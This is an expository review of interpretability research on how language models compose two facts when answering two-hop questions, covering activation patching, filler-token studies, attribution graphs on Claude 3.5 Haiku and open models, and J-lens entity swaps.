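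Shi asked models questions such as who is the head of state of a person's country of citizenship. At the end of the country's description, Shi replaced the hidden state at one layer with the same model's state when reading the country's name in a sentence such as "This is about Japan". This raised accuracy from 3 to 6% with the description alone to 20 to 26%, compared with 22 to 34% when the prompt named the country. These rates are low partly because Shi did not limit the questions to those whose second fact the models knew.

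The replacement worked best at layers 2 to 10 in Qwen2.5-7B, 0 to 10 in Llama 3 8B and 6 to 12 in Qwen3-8B, and the benefit faded at later layers. This supports the sequential account, because a bridge that appears late is less useful for the second hop. It also fits Biran and colleagues' results for Llama 3 8B, where the bridge first appeared at layer 8.9 when the model answered correctly and at 11.9 when it didn't, though the two studies used different questions.

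Shi also took chains that the models answered correctly and blocked all later positions from attending to the end of the description from a chosen layer onward. Blocking from layer 24 in Qwen2.5-7B, 18 in Llama 3 8B or 26 in Qwen3-8B left at least 93% of the answers correct, so by those layers the later positions had already received the information needed for the answer. Blocking from the early layers onward removed only 40 to 48% of the correct answers.

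More than half of the answers therefore survived even when the model could hardly read the bridge at its expected position. The model may have produced some of them from direct associations and others from information at different tokens in the description, which it could still read. Shi did not analyze questions with early answers separately, so it remains unknown whether the bridge matters less on those questions. Gurnee and colleagues found that replacing a bridge takes effect at shallower layers than replacing an answer, which also supports the sequence but leaves the same question open.

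### Extra positions to compute in

All these experiments require the model to answer immediately after the question. In Greenblatt's tests, models answered more two-hop questions correctly when a list of numbers came between the question and the answer. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) examined what two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, compute while processing such filler tokens. The filler was dots, numbers or letters of the alphabet.

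In one task, for example, the model had to give the last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana. This requires recalling Chandigarh and then the last letter of its name. Filler raised accuracy from 61% to 70% in DeepSeek and from 69% to 75% in Kimi. Filler placed before the question, when the model had not yet read it, did not help on any task.

Brauer and colleagues applied the logit lens at the filler positions in the upper half of each network. They subtracted each token's average score over many questions, to remove tokens that appear regardless of the question, and added up the remaining scores across layers and positions. For questions the models answered correctly, the unnamed city or chemical element was among the top two tokens in 67% of cases for DeepSeek and 62% for Kimi. A second language model, given the top 50 tokens, named the city or element in its first two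 guesses in 93% of cases for DeepSeek and 90% for Kimi. When given the tokens from a different question, the second model succeeded in only around 1% of cases.

The bridge entity is thus present at positions where the text contains only dots or numbers, but the experiments on this task did not test whether the model uses it there. Such a test was run on chains of equations, which involve no recalled facts but require the model to compute each variable from the one before it. Filler raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 31% to 61%.

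Without filler, the intermediate values appeared at the answer position, with earlier steps in shallower layers. With 25 filler dots, they followed the same layer order but were spread across the filler positions. Brauer and colleagues copied the stored attention data for the filler from one problem into another that had the same arithmetic but a different intermediate value. The answer matching the copied value rose from a median rank of 236 to 15 in the model's predictions, but the model output it in only 6.4% of cases. The filler therefore influenced the result but seldom determined it alone.

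Filler tokens give a model extra positions but no extra layers. A bridge that emerges at layer 20 of one filler position can affect later positions only from layer 21 onward, which is too late for a lookup that happens at layer 10. Writing the bridge's name in the answer would remove this limit, because the name would re-enter the network at the first layer. Filler does give the model more positions in which to retrieve and hold intermediate results, which may help it resolve a bridge more reliably or keep it separate from the answer. In another of the tasks, adding the atomic numbers of two elements, the first number was easiest to decode in the early filler positions and the second in later ones. These two lookups are independent, so the result shows how a model can divide work between positions, but not how it chains one fact to the next.

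## Whether the second hop uses the same machinery as single-fact recall

A model that can complete "The mother of Stevie Wonder is" has stored the fact that the second hop of the "Superstition" question requires. According to the reuse hypothesis, the model retrieves this fact in the same way for both prompts. Once the hidden state at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" represents Stevie Wonder, the layers that answer the one-hop prompt would also retrieve his mother's name here. The alternative is that the model uses a separate lookup for second hops, which it would have to learn from text that chains facts together.

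To make the hypothesis more precise, let n(ℓ) be the hidden state at "Wonder" after layer ℓ in the one-hop prompt, and let d(ℓ) be the hidden state at the end of the description after the same layer in the two-hop prompt. If d(ℓ) equalled n(ℓ) from an early layer onward, later positions would receive almost the same information in both prompts. The architecture would then nearly guarantee the same answer, since only the other words of the description could interfere. Experiments therefore need to test whether a model brings d(ℓ) close enough to n(ℓ) at an early enough layer.

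The hypothesis therefore predicts that a model will fail a two-hop question if its representation of Stevie Wonder appears after the layers that look up facts about people, or appears in time but in a form those layers can't use. Because both prompts draw on the same stored fact, a model that learns this fact, or has it edited, should be able to use the new or edited fact in two-hop questions without further training.

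### Back-patching

If the bridge entity emerges too late, moving it to an earlier layer should rescue the answer. Biran and colleagues tested this on two-hop questions that a model got wrong although it could answer both single-hop questions. They called the method back-patching:

1. Run the model on the question and save the hidden state at one token after some layer.
2. Run it on the same question again, and overwrite the state at the same token in an earlier layer with the saved one.
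3. Let the remaining layers run as usual and generate an answer.
4. Repeat this for other pairs of layers, and count the question as rescued if at least one pair produces the right answer.

They did this separately for the last token of the head entity and the last token of the prompt.

| Model | Failed questions | Rescued at head entity | Rescued at last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 351 | 41% | 42% |
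| Llama 2 13B | 413 | 32% | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 371 | 39% | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 595 | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 202 | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 372 | 63% | 62% |

The highest rate, 66%, is 134 of 202 questions. A question counts as rescued if patching any pair of layers produces the right answer. The successful pair can differ between questions, so 66% is not the accuracy of any single patch. A 32-layer model has 496 possible pairs. If each had an independent 0.2% chance of producing the right answer, 63% of the questions would be rescued by chance. Neighbouring patches have similar effects, so the true chance rate is probably lower, but these results don't show how much lower.

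A control could estimate it, for example by patching in states from unrelated questions, or by choosing the best pair of layers on half of the questions and testing it on the other half. Biran and colleagues report neither. They found that all the questions the model already answered correctly stayed correct, but this is not very informative, because a question counts as correct if patching at just one pair of layers leaves its answer correct.

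Even when a patch really does correct the answer, it may not have triggered a new lookup. A Patchscope had already found the right answer in a similar share of these questions, so some patches may have only weakened a competing answer. The layers where patching succeeded in Llama 2 13B also don't fully fit the timing explanation. At the head entity, patches worked best when the saved state came from the lower layers, where the bridge normally appears, and in this model the bridge didn't appear later in failed questions than in successful ones. The patch may have allowed a second attempt at identifying the bridge, as Biran and colleagues suggest, rather than moved a finished result to an earlier layer.

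### Inserting the entity at a chosen layer

Shi's experiments put the model's own state for a name such as "Japan" at the end of the description. They test the timing more cleanly because the same layer has to work for all questions. The table compares accuracy at the best layer with accuracy when the prompt contains only the description and when it names the bridge entity.

| Model | Description only | State inserted | Bridge named | Share of gap closed |
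|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6% | 20% | 34% | 50% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3% | 26% | 33% | 77% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4% | 20% | 22% | 89% |

Success in the very first layers is unsurprising, because the state there is still close to the name, so inserting it is almost like writing the name in the prompt. Success as late as layer 10 or 12 is more informative, and so is the failure at later layers, because the state there also represents the right country. Shi also taught Qwen3-4B an invented relation, people's holiday destinations, and found a sharper contrast between earlier and later layers. Inserting the destination at layers 8 to 16 raised second-hop accuracy from 10% to 80%, while inserting it from layer 24 onward gave at most 17%.

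These results support the timing prediction. They show that models can complete the second hop using an ordinary representation of a named entity if that representation is available early enough, but not that models normally produce such a representation from a description.

### Where logit flow locates the failures

Yu and colleagues used logit flow to examine the machinery itself at the level of single neurons. The method first scores each neuron in the MLPs and attention heads by how much its output v raises the log probability of the model's answer s:

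Imp(v) = log p(s | h + v) − log p(s | h)

Here h is the hidden state before the neuron's contribution, and the probabilities come from the logit lens. Neurons in lower layers rarely raise the answer's score directly, so the method measures how strongly they activate the 300 most important attention neurons.

For "Mozart's mother is", this analysis found four stages in Llama 2 7B:

| Stage | Position | What happens |
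|---|---|---|
| Entity subject enrichment | Mozart | MLPs add features of Mozart |
| Entity attribute extraction | Mozart | attention neurons extract these features |
| Relation subject enrichment | "mother" and last token | MLPs process the extracted features further |
| Relation attribute extraction | "mother" and last token | attention and MLP neurons combine them with the relation to give "Maria" |

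When the model processes Mozart's name, it cannot yet favour his mother Maria over his father Leopold, because the relation comes later in the sentence. The difference between their scores grows only at the relation and the last token, starting around layer 19 or 20. Yu and colleagues found the same four stages when they asked about the second fact alone, as in "Maria's spouse is".

To reuse this process for "Mozart's mother's spouse is", the model would have to restart the first stage for Maria, but it identifies her too late. Yu and colleagues locate the failures in relation attribute extraction, where information from the word "mother" favours "Maria" over the correct answer, "Leopold". In activation patching, the position of the first relation accounted for 5.4% of the total effect when Llama 2 7B wrongly answered with the bridge entity and 1.7% when it answered correctly. In Llama 3.1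 8B, the shares were 18% and 5%.

Part of this difference is expected. Logit flow traces whatever the model outputs, so when the output is "Maria", the trace leads to the position where the model identified her. The low share for correct answers is harder to reconcile with the reuse hypothesis. If the model found Leopold through Maria, the position where it identified her should matter a good deal. Yu and colleagues suggest that the last token instead draws mainly on Mozart's own features, which may directly activate knowledge about his mother's spouse. Some correct answers may therefore come from this direct route.

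### Back attention

Their remedy, back attention, lets a lower layer read the results of higher ones. In ordinary attention, a position forms a query and compares it with keys from the same layer to decide which values to take in. Back attention takes the query from a lower layer's states h_low and the keys and values from higher layers' states h_high:

B = softmax(h_low W_Q (h_high W_K)ᵀ / √d) h_high W_V W_O

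The W matrices are trained weights and d is the dimension of the keys. The model first completes a normal forward pass, then adds B to the lower layer's input and runs the layers above it again. Unlike back-patching, this can move information between tokens, and training determines what to move. On the Mozart question, the trained mechanism carried the layer 27–30 states at "mother" into layer 6 at the last token, as intended.

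With back attention at layer 6, accuracy on 3,484 two-hop questions rose from 11.5% to 47.8% in Llama 3 8B and from 3.9% to 34.6% in Qwen2.5-14B. Three other models gained between 30 and 34 percentage points. It is unclear how much of these gains came from the architecture, because the baselines were the original models without any fine-tuning. Training an ordinary component on the same task might also have taught the models the question format or some of the answers.

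Yu and colleagues ran a smaller experiment to separate the effect of architecture from that of training. They trained three transformers from scratch on sums of two and three numbers. The one-layer model reached 83.8% accuracy, the one-layer model with back attention 93.8%, and the two-layer model 92.5%. Back attention therefore helped when all the models had the same training, and the model that used it had only 57% as many parameters as the two-layer model. But the task was arithmetic, so the result doesn't show that back attention lets a model reuse its stored facts.

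### New facts that a model can state but not use

A wrong state at the description can lead to a wrong answer, as happens with some facts learned through fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model. Shi fine-tuned models on changed facts, such as gelato being created in Portugal. The models could repeat these facts 97 to 100% of the time. But when asked for the capital of the country where gelato originated, Qwen2.5-7B still answered "Rome" rather than "Lisbon".

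Across 213 questions of this kind, three fine-tuned models were right about 30% of the time, compared with 51 to 54% for the original models on the same chains with the original facts. The original models knew 86 to 91% of the second facts, so gaps in that knowledge don't explain the drop. Fine-tuning had mostly failed to change the representation that the second hop uses. In Qwen2.5-7B, the state at the end of the description was closer to the new entity than to the old one in 23% of questions before fine-tuning and in fewer than 40% afterwards. Fine-tuning had taught the model to output "Portugal" when asked for the country, but had not made its internal representation of "the country where gelato originated" resemble that of Portugal.

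Replacing that one state with the model's own representation of the new entity raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 21–28%, depending on the fine-tuning method, to 54–55%. The other two models also improved, while inserting the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20% accuracy. The second hop could therefore still work, and the improvement depended on which entity was inserted rather than on the state merely being changed.

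Shi then built the repair into training with a method called LEGIBLE. It adds a penalty for the distance between the two states:

L_read = ‖h(description) − h(name)‖² / ‖h(name)‖²

Here h(description) is the trained model's state at the end of the description, and h(name) is the original model's state after reading the new entity's name. Another term keeps the states for other subjects of the same relation unchanged. With this training, the models answered 62 to 71% of the questions correctly, more than the original models did with their own facts. All the numbers were lower under stricter scoring, but LEGIBLE was still ahead.

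When Shi changed only the target, pulling the state towards the vector that makes the model output the entity's name, accuracy was only 22 or 23%, below that of plain fine-tuning. The vector that represents the name at the model's input did little better, at 25 to 27%. The second hop evidently needs something like the state the model has when it processes text about Portugal, and a state that only makes it output "Portugal" is not enough.

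The models' original knowledge may have a similar weakness. On questions such as where the author of a book died, inserting the author's state at layer 8 raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 27 to 39%. The model could have represented the author in the wrong format, but the insertion would also help if it had not identified the author at all. Shi fitted a linear conversion from description states to name states on half of the authors, and it gave no improvement on the other half. Such a conversion might have worked if the model represented all authors in one consistent but unsuitable format, so missing or irregular representations are at least as plausible.

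### Readable and usable representations in small models

Training models on invented facts makes it easier to tell whether a model lacks the bridge entity or has it but can't use it. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, trained an 8-layer transformer on single facts and on two-hop questions built from some of them. They then took the hidden state at the first relation in one question and inserted it into another question with a different second relation. They counted a patch as successful only if the model gave the correct answer for the inserted bridge entity and the receiving question's second relation. This excludes patches that merely carry over the first question's answer.

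The patches worked best in the middle layers, but only after the model had begun to answer new two-hop questions. Early in training, when the model had only memorized its training examples, the patches almost never worked, even though the logit lens showed the bridge entity in 92% of the states formed from facts that also appeared in two-hop training questions.

That failure has two possible causes, because the model might not have learned the second hop yet. Results from a later stage distinguish between them. By then, the model could answer new questions built from facts that had appeared in two-hop training questions. It still failed when the first fact had appeared only on its own, even though it could already use the second fact. Ye and colleagues could decode the bridge with the logit lens in 81% of the states from these failed questions. When they inserted the states into other questions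 and ran the remaining layers, they could decode it in 99% of cases. The bridge was present but the model could not use it, which is consistent with the format prediction.

With more training, the states for one entity became similar regardless of which fact had produced them, as accuracy on these questions rose. This is a correlation, but Zhang and colleagues found matching causal evidence by swapping states for the same entity in their own 8-layer model. Early in training, the model usually no longer answered correctly after a swap. States from facts that also appeared in two-hop training questions became interchangeable first, as accuracy rose on new questions built from those facts. States from facts seen only on their own became interchangeable later, as accuracy rose on the corresponding questions.

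### Whether both hops use the same stored fact

Even with the bridge entity in the right format, these models can't complete the second hop if the second fact has appeared only on its own. When Ye and colleagues removed certain facts from the second position of all training questions, the model could not use them there, though it could use them as first hops. This contradicts the prediction that knowing a fact on its own is enough to use it as the second hop.

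Zhang and colleagues attribute such failures to upper layers that have not learned to look up these facts, and they checked this by blocking attention three layers at a time. For single facts, blocking attention from the relation to the entity greatly reduced accuracy in the lower layers but had only a minor effect in layers 6 to 8. For two-hop questions, they blocked attention from the second relation to the first, where the bridge is. This had little effect in the lower layers but reduced accuracy to nearly zero in layers 6 to 8, so the two lookups happen in different layers.

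Reuse becomes possible in their network with shared weights, where an entity has similar representations whether or not the question names it. In an ordinary model, the unnamed bridge's state at layer 5 had a cosine similarity of about zero with the same entity's state at layer 1 when it was named, compared with 0.81 in the shared-weight model. When neither fact had appeared in a two-hop training question, the shared-weight model answered 84% of the questions correctly. A version trained on natural-language facts from Wikidata reached 66%.

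Large pretrained models are trained on far more varied text, so their upper layers may have learned many facts in a usable form. But an editing experiment by Shi suggests that they don't simply use the same stored fact for both prompts either. The experiment used AlphaEdit, which writes a new fact into the early MLP layers that process its subject. The three models answered 30 to 58% of two-hop questions correctly when the edit changed the first fact of a chain, whose subject the question names, but 6 to 12% when it changed only the second fact, whose subject is the unnamed bridge.

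The result fits a lookup that begins after the edited early layers have run. Hochman and colleagues found that models can often retrieve a single fact through a second, deeper set of layers, which could still supply the old fact after an edit to the early ones. A direct association between question and answer could also survive such an edit.

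## Tracing the intermediate step with attribution graphs

Most of the experiments so far test for an entity that the researcher chose in advance, often at one token and one layer. An attribution graph instead traces the model's answer back to whatever contributed to it, so a single graph can show both a path through the bridge entity and a path that bypasses it. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which was developed at Anthropic. A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024. Its introductory example is a two-hop prompt, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin".

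### Building the graph

Individual MLP neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes it hard to describe what each one contributes. Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a substitute for the MLP layers, which they call a cross-layer transcoder. It consists of features, artificial neurons that are mostly inactive and that often respond to one recognisable concept. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

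a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W_dec(k→ℓ) a(k), summed over all layers k ≤ ℓ

Here x is the residual stream, a is the list of feature activations, and ŷ is the transcoder's reconstruction of the MLP output y. JumpReLU sets any activation below a threshold to zero. Training minimizes the difference between ŷ and y, plus a penalty that keeps most features inactive. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, and about 235 of them are active at an average token.

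A replacement model uses these features in place of the original model's MLPs, and it doesn't behave exactly like the original. For each prompt they study, Ameisen and colleagues correct it by adding the missing part of each MLP output, y − ŷ, as a fixed quantity. In the graph, this quantity appears as an error node, which affects later features but has no inputs and no interpretable meaning. They also hold the attention patterns, which determine how much each position takes from the others, and the normalisation factors at their values from the original run. The corrected model then gives exactly the original output on that prompt.

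Fixing these quantities makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t has the weight

A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

where w adds up all the direct connections between the two through the residual stream and the attention heads. The sum of a feature's incoming edges is its total input, which determines whether it becomes active.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the graph needs pruning. The method ignores the signs of the edges, converts each node's inputs to shares that add up to 1, and multiplies the shares along every path to the output. A node's influence is the sum of its path strengths. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Texas features supply 50% of the input to "Austin" and Dallas features supply 10% directly. If Dallas features also supply 80% of the input to the Texas features, the path through Texas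 has a strength of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 and the direct path 0.1, so the Dallas features have a total influence of 0.5. The default settings keep the nodes responsible for roughly 80% of the influence, which reduces the number of nodes about tenfold.

In the last step, a researcher manually examines the text that activates each remaining feature and the tokens it promotes, labels the feature, and groups features that play similar roles. These groups, called supernodes, are the boxes in the published diagrams. Understanding one graph usually takes an hour or two.

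### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey and colleagues found several features for the word "capital" and the idea of a capital city, some of which respond in many languages. Another group, which they labelled "say a capital", promotes the names of capitals in general. The Texas group contains features for different contexts connected with the state, such as its law and government, but none specific to Dallas or Austin. The "say Austin" group promotes only the word "Austin".

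The connections between these groups in the graph match the compositional route. The Dallas features, and to a lesser extent the "state" features, activate the Texas features. Separately, the "capital" features activate the "say a capital" features. The Texas and "say a capital" groups then both raise the score of "Austin", partly directly and partly through the "say Austin" group.

Another edge runs from the Dallas features to "say Austin" without passing through Texas. Lindsey and colleagues call it a shortcut and conclude that the model uses both two-step and shortcut reasoning on this prompt. Dallas and Austin often appear together in text, so "Dallas" may make "Austin" more likely whatever the question is. The edge therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model has memorized the answer to the whole question.

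### Suppressing and replacing the groups

The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis about the original model and test it there. They set all the features of one group to −2 times their original activation and recorded the output:

| Suppressed group | Most likely outputs |
|---|---|
| none | Austin 98% |
| Dallas | Albany 34%, Sacramento 33% |
| Texas | nothing above 11%; Austin 6% |
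| capital | Texas 66% |
| say a capital | Texas 76%; Austin 1% |
| state | Austin 91% |

Suppressing the Dallas features reduced the activity of the Texas and "say Austin" features to zero but hardly affected "say a capital", so the model named the capitals of other states. Suppressing "say a capital" left the Texas features active, and the model answered with the state. The answer "Austin" evidently depends on both the Texas features and the signal that the question asks for a capital.

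When the Texas features were suppressed, the probability spread over words such as "located" and "not", which the simplified graph does not predict. Suppressing Dallas leads to other state capitals, and "say a capital" remains active in both cases, so suppressing Texas should lead to them too. The strength of the suppression may explain the difference. Suppressing Dallas only reduces the Texas features to zero, while suppressing Texas directly pushes them to −2 times their normal activation, which never happens in an ordinary run.

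The strength of the intervention also limits what the experiment can show about how much the model relies on the Texas features. If these features normally add 4 units to the score of "Austin", removing them takes away 4 units, but setting them to −2 times their activation takes away 12. A fall from 98% to 6% therefore shows that the Texas features can strongly influence the answer, but not that the model would fail without them. The direct edge from Dallas might be enough to produce "Austin" if the Texas features were absent. Ameisen and colleagues say they often have to use negative values to change the output noticeably. They suspect that intervening on the features captures only part of the mechanism, so the intervention has to overcompensate for the rest.

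Lindsey and colleagues then replaced the bridge entity. They built a second graph for a prompt about the state containing Oakland, identified its California features, and activated those features in the Dallas prompt while suppressing the Texas features at a strength of −2. They did the same with Georgia and three places that are not US states. The strengths in the table are multiples of the features' original activation.

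| Inserted bridge | City in the source prompt | Strength | Most likely output |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Oakland | 2 | Sacramento 97% |
| Georgia | Savannah | 2 | Atlanta 78% |
| British Columbia | Vancouver | 8 | Victoria 92% |
| China | Shanghai | 8 | Beijing 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | Thessaloniki | 8 | Constantinople 93% |

In every case, the output changed to the capital of the inserted place. This would happen if the model chained the two facts, but not if it looked up a stored answer. The replacements are therefore much stronger evidence than the suppressions that the intermediate step influences the answer.

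The source prompts also asked for capitals, but Lindsey and colleagues inserted only the features for the place and left out groups such as "say Sacramento". This makes it less likely that they copied the answer itself, provided they sorted the features correctly.

The researchers suggest that the British Columbia, China and Byzantine Empire features needed a larger strength because they fit less naturally into the mechanism active on the prompt. That is plausible, since the prompt asks about a state, and at least one of the "say a capital" features promotes US state capitals in particular. But an insertion at eight times the usual activation is far from normal processing, so the California and Georgia results are better evidence of how the model ordinarily answers.

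### Where the method can mislead

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present their examples as existence proofs and acknowledge that the selection is biased. The Dallas example is one of the successes, so it cannot show how often Claude 3.5 Haiku composes facts in this way. A failed graph also does not show that the model took the direct route. The transcoder is less likely to have learned features for obscure entities, and error nodes then dominate the graph. A two-hop question about a little-known singer could produce an uninformative graph even if the model identified the singer correctly.

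Grouping features by hand requires judgement when a feature could belong with either the bridge entity (Texas) or the answer (Austin). One feature responds to landmarks in central Texas, and Lindsey and colleagues put it in the "say Austin" group because "Austin" is the token it promotes most. A researcher who looked only at the text that activates it might have assigned it to Texas. They admit that grouping is subjective and loses information, but they fixed their labels and groups before measuring the effects of the interventions, so they could not adjust the groups to fit the results.

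Researchers also choose how much of a graph to include. For the Dallas prompt on Gemma, an open model from Google, a public, hand-curated graph keeps 22 features in five groups. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) sorts 458 features for the same prompt into eight groups. Both summarize the same computation, and the simpler one is bound to look more like a clean chain of steps.

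The group labeled "Texas" consists of features for many Texan contexts, which together may represent the state or only a general association with it. The replacements do not distinguish between these possibilities, because a general association with California could also combine with the signal for "capital" to produce "Sacramento", as in Nanda's example of champagne and Paris.

The replacement model may also use different mechanisms from the original. Ameisen and colleagues measured the gap in a smaller, 18-layer model. Without the corrections for individual prompts, the replacement model with their largest transcoder matched the original's most likely next token on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard, since it included only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. With the corrections, the outputs match by design, but changing one feature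 can still affect the two models differently. One layer after such a change, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the discrepancies grew over later layers.

Lindsey and colleagues' main reply is that they test the important paths on the original model. In a sample of 20 prompts, one feature's influence on another in the graph also correlated well with the effect of removing the first (a rank correlation of 0.72). Some confirmations are less informative than others because the interventions hold the MLP outputs fixed up to a chosen layer, and up to that layer the direct effects agree with the graph automatically. The procedure may therefore guarantee part of the fall in the Texas features after Dallas is suppressed. For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues give the most weight to changes in the model's final output, which the procedure does not guarantee.

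A cross-layer transcoder also obscures the depth at which each hop occurs. Ameisen and colleagues compared it with transcoders that each imitate a single layer, using the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". In the single-layer version, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the two kinds of feature then reinforced each other over several layers. The cross-layer version compressed the repeated Copenhagen features into the first layer, which hid this interaction. Its shorter paths are easier to read, but they cannot show whether the second hop began too late, which Biran and colleagues proposed as a cause of wrong answers.

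The largest gap in the graph is that it records what an attention head carries from one position to another, but not why the head attended there. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traces the answer "B" to the token "B" in the list of options, but does not show how the model recognised 1945 as correct. Graphs for two-hop questions could have the same gap, because in Geva and colleagues' account of recall, the relation steers the heads that extract a fact. The word "capital" might partly determine what the model reads from the position of "Dallas", and no edge would show it. The interventions cannot reveal this effect either, because they also keep the attention patterns fixed.

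Ameisen and colleagues reply that they chose examples in which attention is not the crucial part of the computation, and they call explaining attention patterns one of the most important tasks for future work. The replacements on the Dallas prompt give this reply some support, because they change the answer even though every head keeps the attention pattern it had for Texas.

### Reproductions on open models

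Outside researchers cannot inspect Claude 3.5 Haiku's internals, but they can build attribution graphs for open models. The main tool is Circuit-Tracer, a public library that Hanna and colleagues released in 2025. *CLT-Forge* (2026) introduces a library for cross-layer transcoders.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, reproduced the Dallas result in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct without a transcoder. Their graph uses the model's own MLP neurons and measures each neuron's contribution as its activation multiplied by the derivative of the output scores with respect to it:

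α = m · ∂(sum of the top output scores) / ∂m

This graph uses the original model's neurons, so it has no error nodes for badly reconstructed MLPs, but it still leaves out how attention patterns arise. A clustering algorithm then grouped neurons that depended on the same input tokens and promoted the same outputs, and language models wrote the labels. The researchers set the number of clusters to 64 but did not assign any neurons by hand.

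They tested clusters by setting their activations to zero, a milder intervention than the −2 used on Claude. Before the intervention, "Austin" had a probability of 96.5%. Removing a cluster labelled "Dallas Texas" reduced this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma", presumably the start of "Oklahoma City", to 22.1%. Removing a cluster that promotes the first token of capital cities changed the top output to "Texas", with 93.4%. Claude 3.5 Haiku's top output also changed to "Texas" when its "say a capital" features were suppressed. In both models, the bridge entity becomes the answer once the signal for the second relation is gone. A weak signal for the second relation could also explain why models so often answer two-hop questions with the bridge entity, though neither study tested ordinary errors.

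The "Dallas Texas" result comes closer to testing reliance, and it suggests partial dependence. "Austin" remained the most likely answer after the cluster was removed. The direct route may have supported that answer, but other neurons that represent Texas may have too, since most clusters had little effect individually. The cluster also combines the head entity with the bridge entity, so removing it does not isolate the intermediate step.

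In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) extended the method from one prompt to 100. All the questions asked for a capital, and the bridge entity was a US state in half of them and a country in the other half. They built the graphs for Gemma-2-2B with single-layer transcoders and kept only the 40 to 80 most influential nodes in each. GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, described each feature using five text examples and the tokens that the feature promotes or suppresses, and then grouped the descriptions. This costs about five cents per graph.

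The procedure found a group for the bridge entity in 97 of the 100 graphs. In two others, a person found relevant features that GPT-5 mini had not grouped, and the remaining graph had none. Removing the bridge group lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling its activation raised it. Both effects appeared whether Gemma had answered the prompt correctly or not. So in at least some of its errors, features for the right state or country were active and could support the right answer.

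To check the quality of the automatic groups, Patel and colleagues compared them with groups made by people on 15 other graphs. A language model read a description of each group and picked which of ten features belonged to it. It was right 67% of the time for the human-made groups and 81% for automatic groups of similar size. This shows that the automatic groups have coherent descriptions, but a coherent description can still be wrong about what the features do on a particular prompt.

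The result of 97 out of 100 is much better evidence of generality than a single worked example. It shows that features related to the bridge entity are among the most influential nodes, but not that each graph contains a path from city to state to capital. GPT-5 mini was not given the features' layers, positions or connections. It was given the question and the model's three most likely answers, which could have suggested the bridge entity to it.

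City names are also closely associated with their states. "Dallas" might activate Texas features even in a prompt unrelated to the state, as "sushi" did with "Japan". Building graphs for prompts such as "The mayor of Dallas is" would show how often this happens. Removing or doubling the group does not rule this out, because Texas features activated by association could still make "Austin" more likely. Replacing the bridge in all 100 prompts would be a stronger test.

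## Swapping the intermediate entity to change the answer

Attribution graphs have not yet shown whether replacing the bridge entity changes the answer on a large set of questions. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues published a test of this on Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, three Anthropic models, with most of their experiments on Sonnet 4.5. They used vectors from their J-lens. Each vector belongs to one vocabulary token at one layer, and adding it to a hidden state makes the model more likely to write that token at some point.

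### Exchanging two coordinates

The swap needs two J-lens vectors, one for the entity the model has inferred and one for its replacement. With these vectors as the columns of a matrix V, the calculation is

c = V⁺ h

h_patched = h + V(swap(c) − c)

Here h is a hidden state and V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V. The pseudoinverse gives the two coordinates in c for which the weighted sum of the two vectors comes closest to h. The function "swap" exchanges them.

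Suppose the coordinates are 3 for "spider" and 0.5 for "ant". After the exchange they are 0.5 and 3, so swap(c) − c is −2.5 for "spider" and 2.5 for "ant". The procedure subtracts 2.5 times the "spider" vector from the hidden state and adds 2.5 times the "ant" vector. The part of the hidden state at right angles to both vectors stays the same.

A plain dot product with one entity's vector would also pick up the other entity, because related concepts tend to have similar vectors. If the "spider" and "ant" vectors both had length 1 and their cosine similarity were 0.6, the dot product of this hidden state with "ant" would be 0.5 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.3, of which 1.8 would come from "spider".

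The swap is gentler than the interventions on the Dallas prompt, where Lindsey and colleagues set the Texas features to −2 times their activation and inserted features for other places at up to eight times theirs. An ordinary swap gives the replacement the coordinate that the original entity had in the same hidden state. It is also less localized, because Gurnee and colleagues apply it at every token position. A successful swap therefore doesn't show at which token the model uses the bridge entity, or how it retrieves the second fact. Nanda writes in *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* that the J-lens helps to find a model's variables, but not the algorithm that computes them.

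### Fifty two-hop questions

The best-known example is the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the intermediate layers, the J-lens shows "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "spider" with "ant", the model's most likely output changed from "8" to "6". The prompt was unchanged, so a model that had stored "8" as the answer to the whole phrase should still have output "8".

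They repeated the test on 50 two-hop factual prompts with single-token bridge entities. For each prompt, they picked a random replacement from the same category and counted the swap as successful only if the replacement's answer became the model's most likely output. Swaps succeeded in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. If each prompt supplied one trial, each rate has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, so the gap between Haiku and the larger models could be due to chance.

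When both the compositional and direct routes contribute to an answer, swapping the intermediate entity redirects only the compositional contribution. If the swap changes the answer as intended, this suggests that the compositional contribution was larger than the direct one on that question.

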